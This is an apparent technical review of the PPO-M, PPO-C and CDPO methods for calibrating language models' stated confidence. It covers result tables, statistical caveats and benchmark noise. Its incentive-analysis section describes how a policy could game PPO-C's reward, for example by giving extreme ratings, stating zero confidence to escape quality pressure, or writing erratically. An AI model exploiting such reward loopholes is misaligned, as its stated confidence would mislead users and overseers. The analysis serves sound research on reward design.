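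Every model answered the six question sets in two ways. It first had 16 tokens to give only an option letter or number and a rating, and in the other format it had 256 tokens and explained its reasoning before answering. Leng and colleagues extracted the direct answers with a program and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the step-by-step ones and compare them with the answer key. They sampled responses at a temperature of 1, which makes every answer partly random, and they report one figure per model and test, without error bars.

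### Calibration results

The next table averages results across the six question sets, weighted equally. As before, accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on average stated confidence.

| Model and answer style | Training | ECE | AUC | Accuracy | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct | PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 | 0.541 | 0.95 |
| | Control (PPO†) | 0.459 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 1.00 |
| | PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 | 0.544 | 0.92 |
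| Llama3-8B, step by step | PPO | 0.298 | 0.579 | 0.644 | 0.94 |
| | Control (PPO†) | 0.348 | 0.538 | 0.639 | 0.99 |
| | PPO-M | 0.256 | 0.573 | 0.661 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | PPO | 0.401 | 0.540 | 0.557 | 0.96 |
| | Control (PPO†) | 0.412 | 0.536 | 0.554 | 0.97 |
| | PPO-M | 0.327 | 0.516 | 0.557 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | PPO | 0.337 | 0.557 | 0.634 | 0.97 |
| | Control (PPO†) | 0.333 | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.97 |
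| | PPO-M | 0.272 | 0.602 | 0.635 | 0.91 |

PPO-M had a lower ECE than the control in all 24 comparisons (six question sets, two models and two answer styles). Its ECE was also lower than plain PPO's in 23 of them. In the other, Llama3-8B's step-by-step answers to the professional questions, the two were nearly equal. Accuracy stayed about the same, and PPO-M's chat benchmark scores were close to plain PPO's.

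AUC improves less reliably than ECE, although Leng and colleagues say PPO-M and PPO-C consistently achieve higher AUC values. Compared with plain PPO, PPO-M raised AUC in 11 comparisons, lowered it in 11 and left it unchanged to three decimal places in two. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, for instance, Llama3-8B's ECE improved from 0.173 to 0.121, but its AUC worsened from 0.582 to 0.557. Mistral-7B's step-by-step answers showed the clearest gain, with AUC rising on five of the six sets. With direct answers, the same model's average AUC dropped nearly to chance.

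The direct answers from Mistral-7B show how ECE can improve without better discrimination between right and wrong answers. These are its results after PPO-M, ordered by accuracy:

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.102 | 0.796 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Object counting | 0.483 | 0.425 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.502 | 0.372 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
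| TruthfulQA | 0.607 | 0.245 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.763 | 0.116 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| SciQ | 0.888 | 0.011 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The model appears to have stated a confidence of about 0.9 on almost everything, including arithmetic problems it nearly always got wrong and science questions it nearly always got right. Its ECE on SciQ is very low because its accuracy there also happens to be about 0.9.

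Leng and colleagues' analysis of the ratings fits this reading. PPO-M shifted the distribution slightly away from 10 and towards lower ratings. They also examined the probabilities the models assigned to each possible rating on TruthfulQA, and found that the PPO model strongly favoured 10 while the PPO-M model favoured 9. Lowering every rating by one point would reduce ECE wherever a model is overconfident and would leave AUC unchanged. Leng and colleagues do not test this adjustment, so it is unknown how much PPO-M adds to it. The exception may be Mistral-7B's step-by-step answers, where the rise in AUC suggests more than a uniform shift.

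This also differs from the threshold rule in the loss. A policy that gave low ratings whenever an answer was probably bad would have an average confidence far below 0.9 on GSM8K with direct answers. One likely obstacle is that PPO can reinforce only what the policy writes. Before training, the Llama3-8B SFT model gave nearly every direct GSM8K answer a rating close to 10, so low ratings may have been too rare in the samples for training with the repaired reward model to reinforce them. The prompts may also matter, because PPO-M trains on general instructions. If most of the policy's fluent replies to those resemble chosen responses, a rating of 9 is usually a good choice during training, and the habit could carry over to arithmetic problems. Neither explanation accounts for the move from 10 to 9, since the ideal reward model would score them equally. The move presumably reflects how the actual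 reward model generalises between neighbouring numbers.

#### The headline result

Leng and colleagues say in their introduction that PPO-M cuts Llama3-8B's ECE on GSM8K by 6.44 points and raises accuracy by 2.73 points compared with "vanilla PPO". Their results table shows that both figures come from step-by-step answers and use the control run as the baseline, not plain PPO. ECE fell from 0.2553 in the control to 0.1909, and accuracy rose from 0.7430 to 0.7703. The improvements over plain PPO are slightly larger, at 6.57 points for ECE and 3.11 for accuracy.

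More accurate answers account for nearly half of the 6.57-point fall in ECE, and lower stated confidence for the rest. The accuracy gain may be due to chance. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two such models is about 1.7 points if their errors are independent, and this does not include variation between training runs. It is also unclear why a reward model that scores confidence ratings better would make a policy better at arithmetic.

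#### Changing the share of confidence prompts

Leng and colleagues also varied how many single-turn prompts included the confidence prompt for Llama3-8B. With direct answers, the average ECE was 0.375 at 25% of prompts, 0.398 at 50% and 0.364 at 100%. Calibration got worse and then better as the share increased, which looks more like noise than a real effect of the share. If so, random variation of 0.02 or 0.03 is plausible, and PPO-M's average advantage of 0.036 over plain PPO on the same test is not much larger. Its advantage of 0.084 over the control is less likely to be noise.

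Training with the prompt on every single-turn question produced the highest AUC on SciQ (0.72) and CommonsenseQA (0.63). But MT-Bench scores fell as the share of single-turn questions with the prompt rose, so Leng and colleagues kept that share at 25%.

### Adding the ordinary preference loss

The PPO-M loss does not train the reward model to score chosen responses above rejected ones. Adding the ordinary preference loss during retraining could help preserve that ordering, and Leng and colleagues tried this for Llama3-8B. They report that the retrained reward model separated chosen from rejected responses about equally well without the added loss, and that the combined loss did not improve calibration after PPO.

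The paper's table for this comparison appears to contain a copying error. All 19 figures in the row for the original loss match those given elsewhere for a variant of PPO-C, and they differ from PPO-M's main results. For example, the ECE on GSM8K with direct answers is 0.864 in this row but 0.839 in the main results table.

The combined loss looks worse in the main results. Its average ECE with direct answers was 0.453, compared with 0.375 for PPO-M and 0.459 for the control with the original reward model. Its accuracy and ECE added up to 0.99, so the policy must have rated its confidence at or near 10 for most answers. The added term therefore seems to have cancelled nearly all of PPO-M's improvement in calibration. Leng and colleagues do not explain why. The term may have widened the score gaps between responses, which would make the confidence rating a smaller part of the reward. This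 would be worth checking before using the combination, since the safeguard looks harmless in theory.

### The DPO version

A DPO model defines its own implicit reward, so the two rating terms can train a language model directly. Calibrated DPO (CDPO) adds them to the ordinary DPO loss with a weight of 0.5 for Mistral-7B and 1.0 for Llama3-8B. Leng and colleagues keep the ordinary loss because DPO models distinguish chosen from rejected responses by subtle differences in probability, which further training could erase. They started from public models already trained with DPO and compared CDPO with DPO†, which applies ordinary DPO to the same new pairs without the rating terms. CDPO's training data include bad responses with low ratings, so the loss can make a low rating more likely even if the model would almost never have written one. PPO-M, by contrast, depends on the ratings that the policy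 samples.

CDPO changed the ratings more than PPO-M did and improved AUC more consistently. With step-by-step answers, Mistral-7B's average ECE was 0.329 after the original DPO, 0.241 after DPO† and 0.184 after CDPO, while AUC rose from 0.564 to 0.609 and then 0.657. The additional preference data, without any ratings, produced about 60% of the fall in ECE. For Llama3-8B, DPO† left ECE at 0.348, and CDPO lowered it to 0.258, but step-by-step accuracy fell from 57.7% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 64.8% to 56.7% on object counting. MT-Bench scores hardly changed, from 7.83 to 7.85 for Mistral-7B and from 7.67 to 7.68 for Llama3-8B. Arena-Hard rose from 13.4 to 15.9 for Mistral-7B but fell from 15.9 to 14.7 for Llama3-8B. DPO† also raised Mistral-7B's score, to 14.3, and lowered Llama3-8B's, to 15.2. Leng and colleagues suggest that insufficient tuning or the make-up of the calibration data may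 explain the decline.

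## Adjusting the score during training: PPO-C

PPO-M needs preference pairs and another round of reward-model training. PPO-C, the other method from Leng and colleagues, keeps the reward model unchanged and adjusts the score that PPO receives. It removes the confidence rating before the reward model scores the response, so the reward model's bias toward high ratings can't affect the score. A formula then raises or lowers the score depending on how well the rating fits the score.

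### The algorithm

The training prompts are the same as for PPO-M. When a prompt asks for a confidence rating, PPO-C takes these steps:

1. Read the stated confidence and rescale it to a number s between 0 and 1.
2. Remove the rating from the response.
3. Score what remains with the original reward model, which gives r.
4. Update D, a running average of scores: new D = 0.1 × (mean score of the new batch) + 0.9 × (old D).
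5. Give PPO the adjusted score r + w(r − D)(s − 0.5), where w = 2.

If a response has no rating, s counts as 0.5 and the score stays at r. Responses to ordinary prompts also keep their original scores.

The table shows the adjusted scores for two responses when D is 1.0.

| Score without the rating | Adjusted score at s = 0.2 | At s = 0.5 | At s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.72 |
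| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.40 | −0.08 |

The better response scores 0.4 above the average, so a rating of 9 adds 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32 to its score and a rating of 2 subtracts 0.24. The other response scores 0.6 below the average, so a rating of 9 subtracts 0.48 and a rating of 2 adds 0.36. PPO-C treats a response as good if it scores above the running average, so it needs no answer key or labelled pairs during training.

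### Incentives in the formula

Leng and colleagues do not analyse the incentives that the formula creates, but a rearrangement makes them visible. When w is 2, the adjusted score equals

D + 2s(r − D).

A higher rating raises the adjusted score if the response beats the average and lowers it if the response falls below. At s = 0.5, the adjusted score is r. At s = 1, the response's distance from the average counts double, and at s = 0 it does not count.

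#### A pull towards 0 and 10

The adjusted score rises linearly with the confidence rating s when a response scores above D and falls linearly when it scores below, so the best rating is 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. A response 0.01 above D should therefore receive the same rating as one 3 points above it. PPO-M's loss also leads to a threshold, but it does not distinguish between ratings of 7 and 10. PPO-C rewards a 10 more than a 7 when the response scores above D, and less when it scores below.

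The penalty for drifting from the reference model would not prevent this if training ran to convergence. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to rate the response that scored 1.4 as a 9 or a 10. At the initial coefficient for Llama3-8B, 0.01, the policy that best balances adjusted score against penalty would choose 10 over 9 by odds of nearly 3,000 to 1.

A term that is quadratic in s would let an intermediate rating earn the highest adjusted score. For example, subtracting 2(s − 0.5)² from the adjusted score would make 7 the best rating for the response that scored 1.4 and 2 the best for the one that scored 0.4. The rating would then reflect how far the score is from the average, though still not the chance that the answer is correct. Leng and colleagues did not test such a term.

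#### No reward for quality at zero confidence

When a response has a confidence rating of 0 (s = 0), its adjusted score is D regardless of its quality. If even the policy's best answer to a prompt would score below D, the policy maximizes its adjusted score by stating zero confidence, and improving the answer then has no effect on that score. Making the answer worse doesn't raise the adjusted score either, but only because w is no higher than 2. With w = 3, the adjusted score of a response rated 0 would fall by half a point for every point its original score rose.

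High ratings increase the weight of quality instead. The Llama3-8B SFT model starts by rating most answers close to 10, so PPO-C at first almost doubles that weight on prompts that ask for confidence. The weight shrinks as the policy lowers its ratings.

Together, the two effects favour erratic writing. Suppose D is 1.0. A policy whose responses always score 1.0 has an adjusted score of 1.0. Another policy's responses score 2.0 half the time and 0 the other half, and it rates them 10 and 0 respectively. Its adjusted scores are 3.0 and 1.0, which average 2.0, even though its responses are no better on average. This advantage depends on the policy's ratings accurately predicting the reward model's scores, so it would matter more for a well-calibrated policy than for the ones Leng and colleagues trained.

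#### One average for every prompt

D pools scores from all kinds of prompts, but the preference loss only makes scores comparable between answers to the same prompt. Suppose that a reward model scores cooking answers around 3 and legal answers around −1, for reasons unrelated to their quality, and that D is 1. High confidence then raises the reward for a poor cooking answer that scores 2.5 and lowers it for an excellent legal answer that scores 0. The policy can raise its adjusted score by learning to give cooking answers a confidence of 10 and legal answers a confidence of 0, without learning which answers are right.

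Some score differences between prompts carry useful information. If a reward model scores legal answers lower because the policy's legal answers are worse, lower confidence is appropriate, and a shared average preserves that difference. Subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt, as described later under centred rewards, would remove both the arbitrary offset and this information. Whether the shared average helps or hurts therefore depends on how closely a reward model's offsets correspond to the difficulty of the prompts. Leng and colleagues do not report scores by type of prompt.

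Adding the same constant to every score is harmless, because D soon rises by the same amount and r − D returns to its earlier value. But multiplying every score by a constant also multiplies the size of the adjustment. The study's two model families use different reward models, so w = 2 may affect ratings more strongly in one family than in the other.

### Calibration results

The comparison runs are the ones from the PPO-M experiment, including the control (PPO†). The table gives averages over the six question sets.

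| Model and answer style | ECE, PPO | ECE, control | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C | AUC, PPO | AUC, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct | 0.411 | 0.459 | 0.375 | 0.334 | 0.545 | 0.542 |
| Llama3-8B, step by step | 0.298 | 0.348 | 0.256 | 0.208 | 0.579 | 0.575 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 0.401 | 0.412 | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.540 | 0.539 |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.272 | 0.296 | 0.557 | 0.596 |

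PPO-C had a lower ECE than both plain PPO and the control in all 24 comparisons. For Llama3-8B, it reduced ECE by 0.08 to 0.09 compared with plain PPO, well above the 0.02 or 0.03 that could plausibly come from random variation between runs. The reduction for Mistral-7B was 0.04 to 0.05, which is closer to that range and so less certain. On average, PPO-C had a lower ECE than PPO-M for Llama3-8B but a higher one for Mistral-7B. Its average accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of plain PPO's in every row.

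On GSM8K with step-by-step answers, Llama3-8B's ECE fell from 0.257 under plain PPO to 0.155 under PPO-C, a bigger improvement than the PPO-M result in Leng and colleagues' introduction. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points, so most of the 10-point fall in ECE came from lower confidence ratings.

AUC rose in 16 of the 24 comparisons with plain PPO and fell in 8. Six of the 16 increases came from Mistral-7B's step-by-step answers, one on each question set. In the other three rows, average AUC hardly changed, so PPO-C lowered ratings without making them more informative.

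#### Llama3-8B's direct answers

Llama3-8B's direct answers show the pattern in detail. The table lists the question sets by accuracy after PPO-C.

| Question set | Accuracy, PPO-C | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO-C | Accuracy + ECE, PPO | Accuracy + ECE, PPO-C | AUC, PPO | AUC, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.105 | 0.884 | 0.803 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.446 | 0.425 | 0.349 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
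| Professional knowledge | 0.480 | 0.408 | 0.332 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Object counting | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.441 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.770 | 0.173 | 0.046 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| SciQ | 0.906 | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The most impressive result is on CommonsenseQA, where ECE fell from 0.1729 to 0.0457. AUC barely changed (0.5815 to 0.5835), and accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. ECE fell mainly because the model's average confidence dropped from about 0.94 to about 0.82, close to its accuracy of 0.77.

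Confidence fell by a similar amount on arithmetic problems, where it needed to fall much further. On GSM8K, the model still reported about 90% confidence in answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, which left an ECE of 0.8025. Across the six sets, average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, dropped by 0.04 to 0.12, or roughly half a point to one point on the 10-point scale, and the size of the drop depended little on how overconfident the model had been.

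On TruthfulQA, ECE improved while AUC fell from 0.5443 to 0.4856. With 817 questions, the standard error of an AUC near one half is about 0.02, so the new AUC is indistinguishable from chance. With step-by-step answers, ECE also improved, from 0.473 to 0.329, while AUC fell from 0.585 to 0.519. This may be because TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions. If a reward model gives a fluently stated myth an above-average score, PPO-C rewards the policy for stating that myth confidently. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and Mistral-7B did not show the same pattern on these questions. Its AUC fell slightly with direct answers and rose with step-by-step ones.

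#### Did the ratings move to the extremes?

On CommonsenseQA, the trained model must have given many ratings between 0 and 10, although the formula predicts only those two extremes. If every rating were 0 or 10, ECE would equal the share of answers that were either wrong and rated 10 or right and rated 0. The model's ECE of 0.046 would then mean that its ratings matched correctness on about 95% of the questions, and AUC would be at least 0.90. The actual AUC was 0.58.

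One likely reason is that the incentive was too weak to change the ratings fully in 40 rounds of training. For the response that scored 1.4 in the example, raising the rating from 9 to 10 adds only 0.08 to the adjusted score, far less than the gap between a good answer and a poor one. The starting distribution of ratings also matters because, as with PPO-M, training can reinforce only the ratings that the policy samples, and ratings near 0 were probably rare. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same limit for GRPO. A longer run, or an SFT model with more varied ratings, might therefore produce the extreme ratings that this experiment did not.

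#### The unexplained general drop

The general drop in ratings is harder to explain. If the policy cannot tell its good responses from its bad ones, and its responses to confidence prompts score D on average, then high and low ratings receive the same average reward, so the formula does not push ratings down.

Removing the rating may be responsible. As Leng and colleagues describe the algorithm, step 2 strips the rating from the response, but the prompt given to the reward model still asks for one. A reward model could give the response a lower score for ignoring that instruction. If D also covers scores from ordinary prompts, most responses to confidence prompts would then score below D, and lower ratings would receive higher rewards. Reporting the average of r − D on those responses would show whether this happens. If this explanation is right, part of PPO-C's improvement comes from an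 accidental penalty on confidence in general, and the size of that penalty would depend on how much the reward model lowers scores for ignored instructions.

The experiment also lacks a run that strips the rating but makes no adjustment. The control differs from PPO-C in both respects, so comparing the two cannot separate the benefit of hiding the rating from that of the adjustment. The run with the weakest adjustment, w = 0.5, is the closest substitute. Its average ECE for Llama3-8B's direct answers was 0.410, almost the same as plain PPO's 0.411 and well below the control's 0.459. This suggests that hiding the rating mainly undoes the harm of training on confidence prompts with a biased reward model, and that improving on plain PPO needs a stronger adjustment.

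### The running average

The weight on each new batch controls how quickly D follows the policy's scores. Leng and colleagues compared their choice of 0.1 with the two extremes. At a weight of 1, D is the current batch's mean score, and at 0 it stays at its starting value, the reward model's mean score on the evaluation set from its own training. The table gives averages over the six question sets for Llama3-8B's direct answers.

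| Weight on the new batch | ECE | AUC | Accuracy + ECE | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.511 | 1.00 | 7.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.334 | 0.542 | 0.87 | 7.87 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.91 | 7.97 |

With a fixed D, PPO-C failed to calibrate the model. Its average ECE was close to the control's 0.459, and the sum of accuracy and ECE shows that the model rated nearly every answer 10. PPO raises the policy's scores, so eventually almost every response, even a poor one, may score above a fixed D. The formula would then reward high confidence on almost every response. Leng and colleagues do not report how the scores moved relative to D, but the result fits this explanation.

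A weight of 1 led to slightly higher ratings than a weight of 0.1, and ECE was worse on all six question sets. The reasoning above suggests that ratings should have been lower, because a weight of 1 removes the lag in the slower average. When scores rise steadily, an average with a weight of 0.1 eventually trails the current batch by nine times the rise per update. If scores rose by 0.05 per update, D would lag by 0.45, and the typical response would look better than average.

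Leng and colleagues chose 0.1 because it balances stability against short-term variation. Random variation between batches probably doesn't explain the poorer result at a weight of 1, at least if each batch is a full round of 512 responses, because the mean of 512 scores varies by only about 4% of the scores' standard deviation. The difference in average ECE, 0.039, is not far above the likely variation between training runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that D has to change during training, but it doesn't establish well how fast D should change.

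Leng and colleagues write that a weight of 0, which keeps the average fixed, was worse than 0.1 on both calibration and chat quality, as measured by MT-Bench. But their table for PPO-C shows a higher MT-Bench score at 0 (7.97) than at 0.1 (7.87). The statement is true of a variant of PPO-C that they tested in the same way, which scored 7.79 at 0 and 8.05 at 0.1.

### The threshold variant

That variant uses D only to decide whether a response counts as good or bad. The size of the adjustment depends on the score itself:

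- if r ≥ D, the adjusted score is r + w|r|(s − 0.5)
- if r < D, the adjusted score is r − w|r|(s − 0.5)

In the original formula, a response that scores close to D receives almost no adjustment. The threshold variant applies a full adjustment as soon as the score reaches D, which creates a jump. With D = 1.0, w = 1 and a confidence rating of 10, a response that scores 0.99 receives 0.50 and one that scores 1.01 receives 1.52. At a rating of 0 the jump reverses, and the same two responses receive 1.49 and 0.51. A policy that states low confidence can therefore lose about one point by improving its answer slightly.

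The factor |r| is also hard to justify, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would make the adjustment eleven times as large for a response that originally scored 1. On a scale where the threshold D is near 0, responses that score close to D would receive hardly any adjustment.

Despite these faults, the variant performed about as well as the original. For Llama3-8B's direct answers, Leng and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.390 for the variant and 0.410 for the original at w = 0.5. At w = 1, both averaged 0.370, and the variant had a slightly lower AUC (0.522 against 0.532). Leng and colleagues consider the variant a viable alternative. The similar results suggest that, in a short run, the direction of the adjustment matters more than its exact size.

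Changing the weight in the running average gave the same order of results as before. The variant's average ECE was 0.390 at a weight of 0.1, 0.434 at a weight of 1 and 0.449 with a fixed D. Because a weight of 0.1 did best under both formulas, its advantage is somewhat less likely to be due to chance, although each figure still comes from a single training run.

### Combining PPO-C with PPO-M

PPO-M and PPO-C act at different points, so Leng and colleagues also combined them, scoring responses with PPO-M's reward model and then applying the PPO-C adjustment. For Llama3-8B's direct answers, the combination had an average ECE of 0.436, worse than plain PPO or either method alone. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 5.4%, about half the level under either method. For step-by-step answers, the ECE was lower, at 0.282, but still worse than with PPO-M (0.256) or PPO-C (0.208) alone.

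Leng and colleagues suggest that PPO-M and PPO-C conflict because PPO-M fine-tunes its reward model on responses that include ratings, while PPO-C removes the ratings before scoring. The resulting scores may be a poor basis for comparison with a running average.

The PPO-M loss is a more specific reason to expect trouble, because it does not constrain the general level of each response's score. This did little harm on RewardBench, but RewardBench ranks responses to the same prompt, while PPO-C compares each score with an average over all prompts. If fine-tuning shifted scores by different amounts for different prompts, the shift would not affect the RewardBench rankings, but it would directly change the reward for confidence in PPO-C.

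### Use since publication

Leng and colleagues released their code, but no independent replication of PPO-C is known, nor is any later system that uses it. The evidence for the method therefore consists of one run per setting on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Later work on training stated confidence has mostly used a different approach. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, this training typically uses GRPO and rewards confidence based on whether the answer is correct. It therefore doesn't need a running average as a proxy for correctness, but it is limited to questions with checkable answers.

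## How PPO-M and PPO-C performed in open conversation

Leng and colleagues report that PPO-M and PPO-C improve calibration on quiz questions without making the policy worse at conversation, with chat scores comparable to plain PPO's or slightly higher. Their evidence is one MT-Bench score and one Arena-Hard score for each model. Only these two benchmarks test open conversation. The paper's six question sets include what it calls "open-ended generation", but this refers to tasks such as object counting, where the model writes a number instead of choosing a letter and there is still one correct answer.

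### The scores

| Model | Training | MT-Bench | Gap to PPO | Arena-Hard | Gap to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | SFT | 7.34 | −0.66 | 10.0 | −4.6 |
| | PPO | 8.00 | | 14.6 | |
| | Control (PPO†) | 7.81 | −0.19 | 13.4 | −1.2 |
| | PPO-M | 8.05 | +0.05 | 14.1 | −0.5 |
| | PPO-C | 7.87 | −0.13 | 13.7 | −0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 7.65 | −0.19 | 9.2 | −1.3 |
| | PPO | 7.84 | | 10.5 | |
| | Control (PPO†) | 7.83 | −0.01 | 11.7 | +1.2 |
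| | PPO-M | 7.95 | +0.11 | 9.9 | −0.6 |
| | PPO-C | 7.92 | +0.08 | 11.4 | +0.9 |

PPO-M scored higher than plain PPO on MT-Bench but lower on Arena-Hard for both Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. PPO-C scored lower than plain PPO on both benchmarks for Llama3-8B and higher on both for Mistral-7B. Averaged across both methods and both models, the difference from plain PPO was +0.03 on MT-Bench and −0.3 on Arena-Hard. Every PPO variant scored higher than its SFT model on both benchmarks.

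The gaps amount to very few judgments. On Arena-Hard, 0.9 points equals four or five wins in 500 queries. MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, so taking one point off 21 of the 160 replies would produce a gap of 0.13.

### How large a gap the benchmarks can detect

Leng and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs for these scores, and they do not name the judge. Their DPO experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. They re-evaluated a public Llama3-8B SFT model and got 6.44 on MT-Bench, while another group had published 6.6 for the same model. That difference of 0.16 may partly reflect different judge versions, but it is larger than any MT-Bench gap between plain PPO and either PPO-M or PPO-C. The model's two Arena-Hard scores were closer, at 3.1 and 3.3.

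Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared the precision of Arena-Hard and MT-Bench on 20 leading models in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, which introduced Arena-Hard. They resampled each benchmark's judgments 100 times to estimate a 95% interval for every model's score, then counted the pairs of models whose intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs and MT-Bench 22.6%. The models ranged from Llama-2-70B-chat to GPT-4 Turbo, so most pairs probably differed much more than two PPO runs from the same SFT model would.

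Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated the smallest gap that such benchmarks can reliably detect. Nine language-model judges scored the answers of 42 systems three times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand then split the variation in the scores into parts due to the system, the question, the judge and their interactions. For one judge and one run, the smallest detectable gap at the 95% level has the form

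1.96 × √(2(a + b/n)),

where n is the number of questions. The term a is the variance that arises because particular judges favour particular systems, and more questions do not reduce it. The term b is the variance from question to question, including the judge's own inconsistency.

For MT-Bench questions, Anand puts the detectable gap at 0.63 with 30 questions and 0.54 with all 80. On MT-Bench's 1-to-10 scale, 0.54 corresponds to about 0.97 points. Anand also ran a smaller experiment in which judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, as Arena-Hard does. With 500 questions, the detectable gap in win rate was 10.1 points.

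These figures are too strict if the question is only which of two policies a given judge prefers. In that case a is not an error and only b/n matters. Solving for a and b from Anand's figures at different question counts, then dropping a, gives a detectable gap of about 0.45 points on MT-Bench and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. A simple binomial calculation for two independent models with win rates near 14% gives a similar 4.3 points for Arena-Hard.

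| Quantity | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable gap, if the result should hold for other judges | 0.97 | 10.1 |
| Detectable gap, for one fixed judge | 0.45 | 4.1 |
| PPO's gain over SFT, Llama3-8B | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| PPO's gain over SFT, Mistral-7B | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| Largest gap between plain PPO and PPO-M or PPO-C | 0.13 | 0.9 |

Only Llama3-8B's gain from SFT to PPO exceeds the fixed-judge thresholds. The gaps relevant to the claim about PPO-M and PPO-C are less than a third of those thresholds.

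The thresholds are approximate. Anand used a general scoring rubric instead of MT-Bench's own. Policies trained from the same SFT model probably succeed and fail on many of the same questions, which makes comparisons between them more precise. But the thresholds do not include variation between training runs, and each score in the table comes from a single run.

Inconsistent judging alone could account for gaps of this size. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge sampled at a temperature of 1 changed its verdict on an average of 13.6% of questions when it judged them again. At that rate, 68 verdicts would change in a 500-question comparison. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, most would cancel out, and the win rate would typically move by about 1.6 points. Arena-Hard should be steadier because its judge sees each pair of responses twice, once in each order.

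Anand collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, and all of them were below the 0.54 threshold once converted to the same scale. Leng and colleagues need to show that there was no loss, which is difficult because a noisy benchmark makes a real loss easy to miss. PPO-C scored 0.13 below plain PPO on MT-Bench for Llama3-8B. With a margin of 0.45 either way, the true loss could be as large as 0.58, which is most of what PPO gained over SFT.

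Together, the runs make a loss that large unlikely. Leng and colleagues report MT-Bench scores for 16 Llama3-8B policies trained with some version of PPO, including all the variants in their appendix. The scores range from 7.74 to 8.05 and average 7.90, well above the SFT model's 7.34. Their standard deviation is 0.11. The fixed-judge threshold implies that noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.16 if all 16 policies were equally good. The MT-Bench scores therefore support the claim that these policies keep most of PPO's gain, but they give little reason to rank one variant above another.

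### The strength of the PPO-C adjustment

Leng and colleagues report a trade-off within PPO-C. The coefficient w sets how strongly the stated confidence changes the score, and they trained Llama3-8B with three values of w. The table also includes plain PPO and the threshold variant for comparison. ECE is the average over the six question sets with direct answers.

| Training | w | ECE | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
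|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | | 0.411 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO-C | 0.5 | 0.410 | 8.03 | 14.7 |
| PPO-C | 1.0 | 0.370 | 7.91 | 13.8 |
| PPO-C | 2.0 | 0.334 | 7.87 | 13.7 |
| Threshold variant | 0.5 | 0.390 | 8.05 | not reported |
| Threshold variant | 1.0 | 0.370 | 7.76 | not reported |

As w rises from 0.5 to 2.0, ECE improves and the two chat scores fall by 0.16 and 1.0. Leng and colleagues chose 2.0 because calibration was their main aim. The drops are too small to show by themselves that raising w harms chat quality, and three unrelated scores would descend in order one time in six. But the threshold variant also lost MT-Bench points at the higher setting, so a real harm is plausible.

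The sweep also qualifies the claim that PPO-C improves calibration without harming conversation, because no single setting produced both the full calibration gain and plain PPO's chat scores. At w = 0.5, PPO-C matched plain PPO's chat scores, but its ECE on direct answers was no better. At w = 2.0, its ECE was clearly better, but both chat scores were slightly lower. The threshold variant at 0.5 came closer, with a small improvement in ECE and an MT-Bench score of 8.05, although Leng and colleagues did not report its Arena-Hard score.

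It would make sense for a larger w to hurt conversation, because the rating then accounts for more of the reward. If two equally good replies have different ratings, their scores differ more, and PPO reinforces everything in the higher-scoring reply, including wording unrelated to the rating. This adds noise to what the policy learns about writing. If this is the cause, more training data should reduce the harm.

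Combining PPO-M and PPO-C gave worse calibration than either method alone. The combined policy scored 7.82 on MT-Bench, below both methods, and 14.7 on Arena-Hard, above both. Noise is the simpler explanation for these mixed results, although the combined policy could be better at technical queries and worse at multi-turn conversation.

### Do repeated confidence prompts lower chat quality?

In the main results for Llama3-8B, the control run had the lowest chat scores of the four PPO-trained policies. Leng and colleagues suggest that repeating the same confidence prompt throughout training made the training prompts less diverse. To test this, they trained PPO-M with larger shares of confidence prompts. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 with 25% confidence prompts to 7.88 with 50% and 7.74 with 100%. They conclude that the results "consistently confirm" a negative relationship.

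The main results fit this explanation poorly. PPO-M used the same training prompts as the control but scored 0.24 higher on MT-Bench and 0.7 higher on Arena-Hard, so repetition cannot explain the difference between them. For Mistral-7B, the control had the highest Arena-Hard score of all five models, at 11.7, and its MT-Bench score was only 0.01 below plain PPO's. If repetition generally reduced chat quality, it should have done so here too.

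PPO-M's score fell from 8.05 to 7.74 as the share of confidence prompts rose. Repetition might still explain this decline, since only the prompts changed between those runs. But the drop is within the 0.45 margin for a fixed judge, and if it is real, it has at least two other possible causes.

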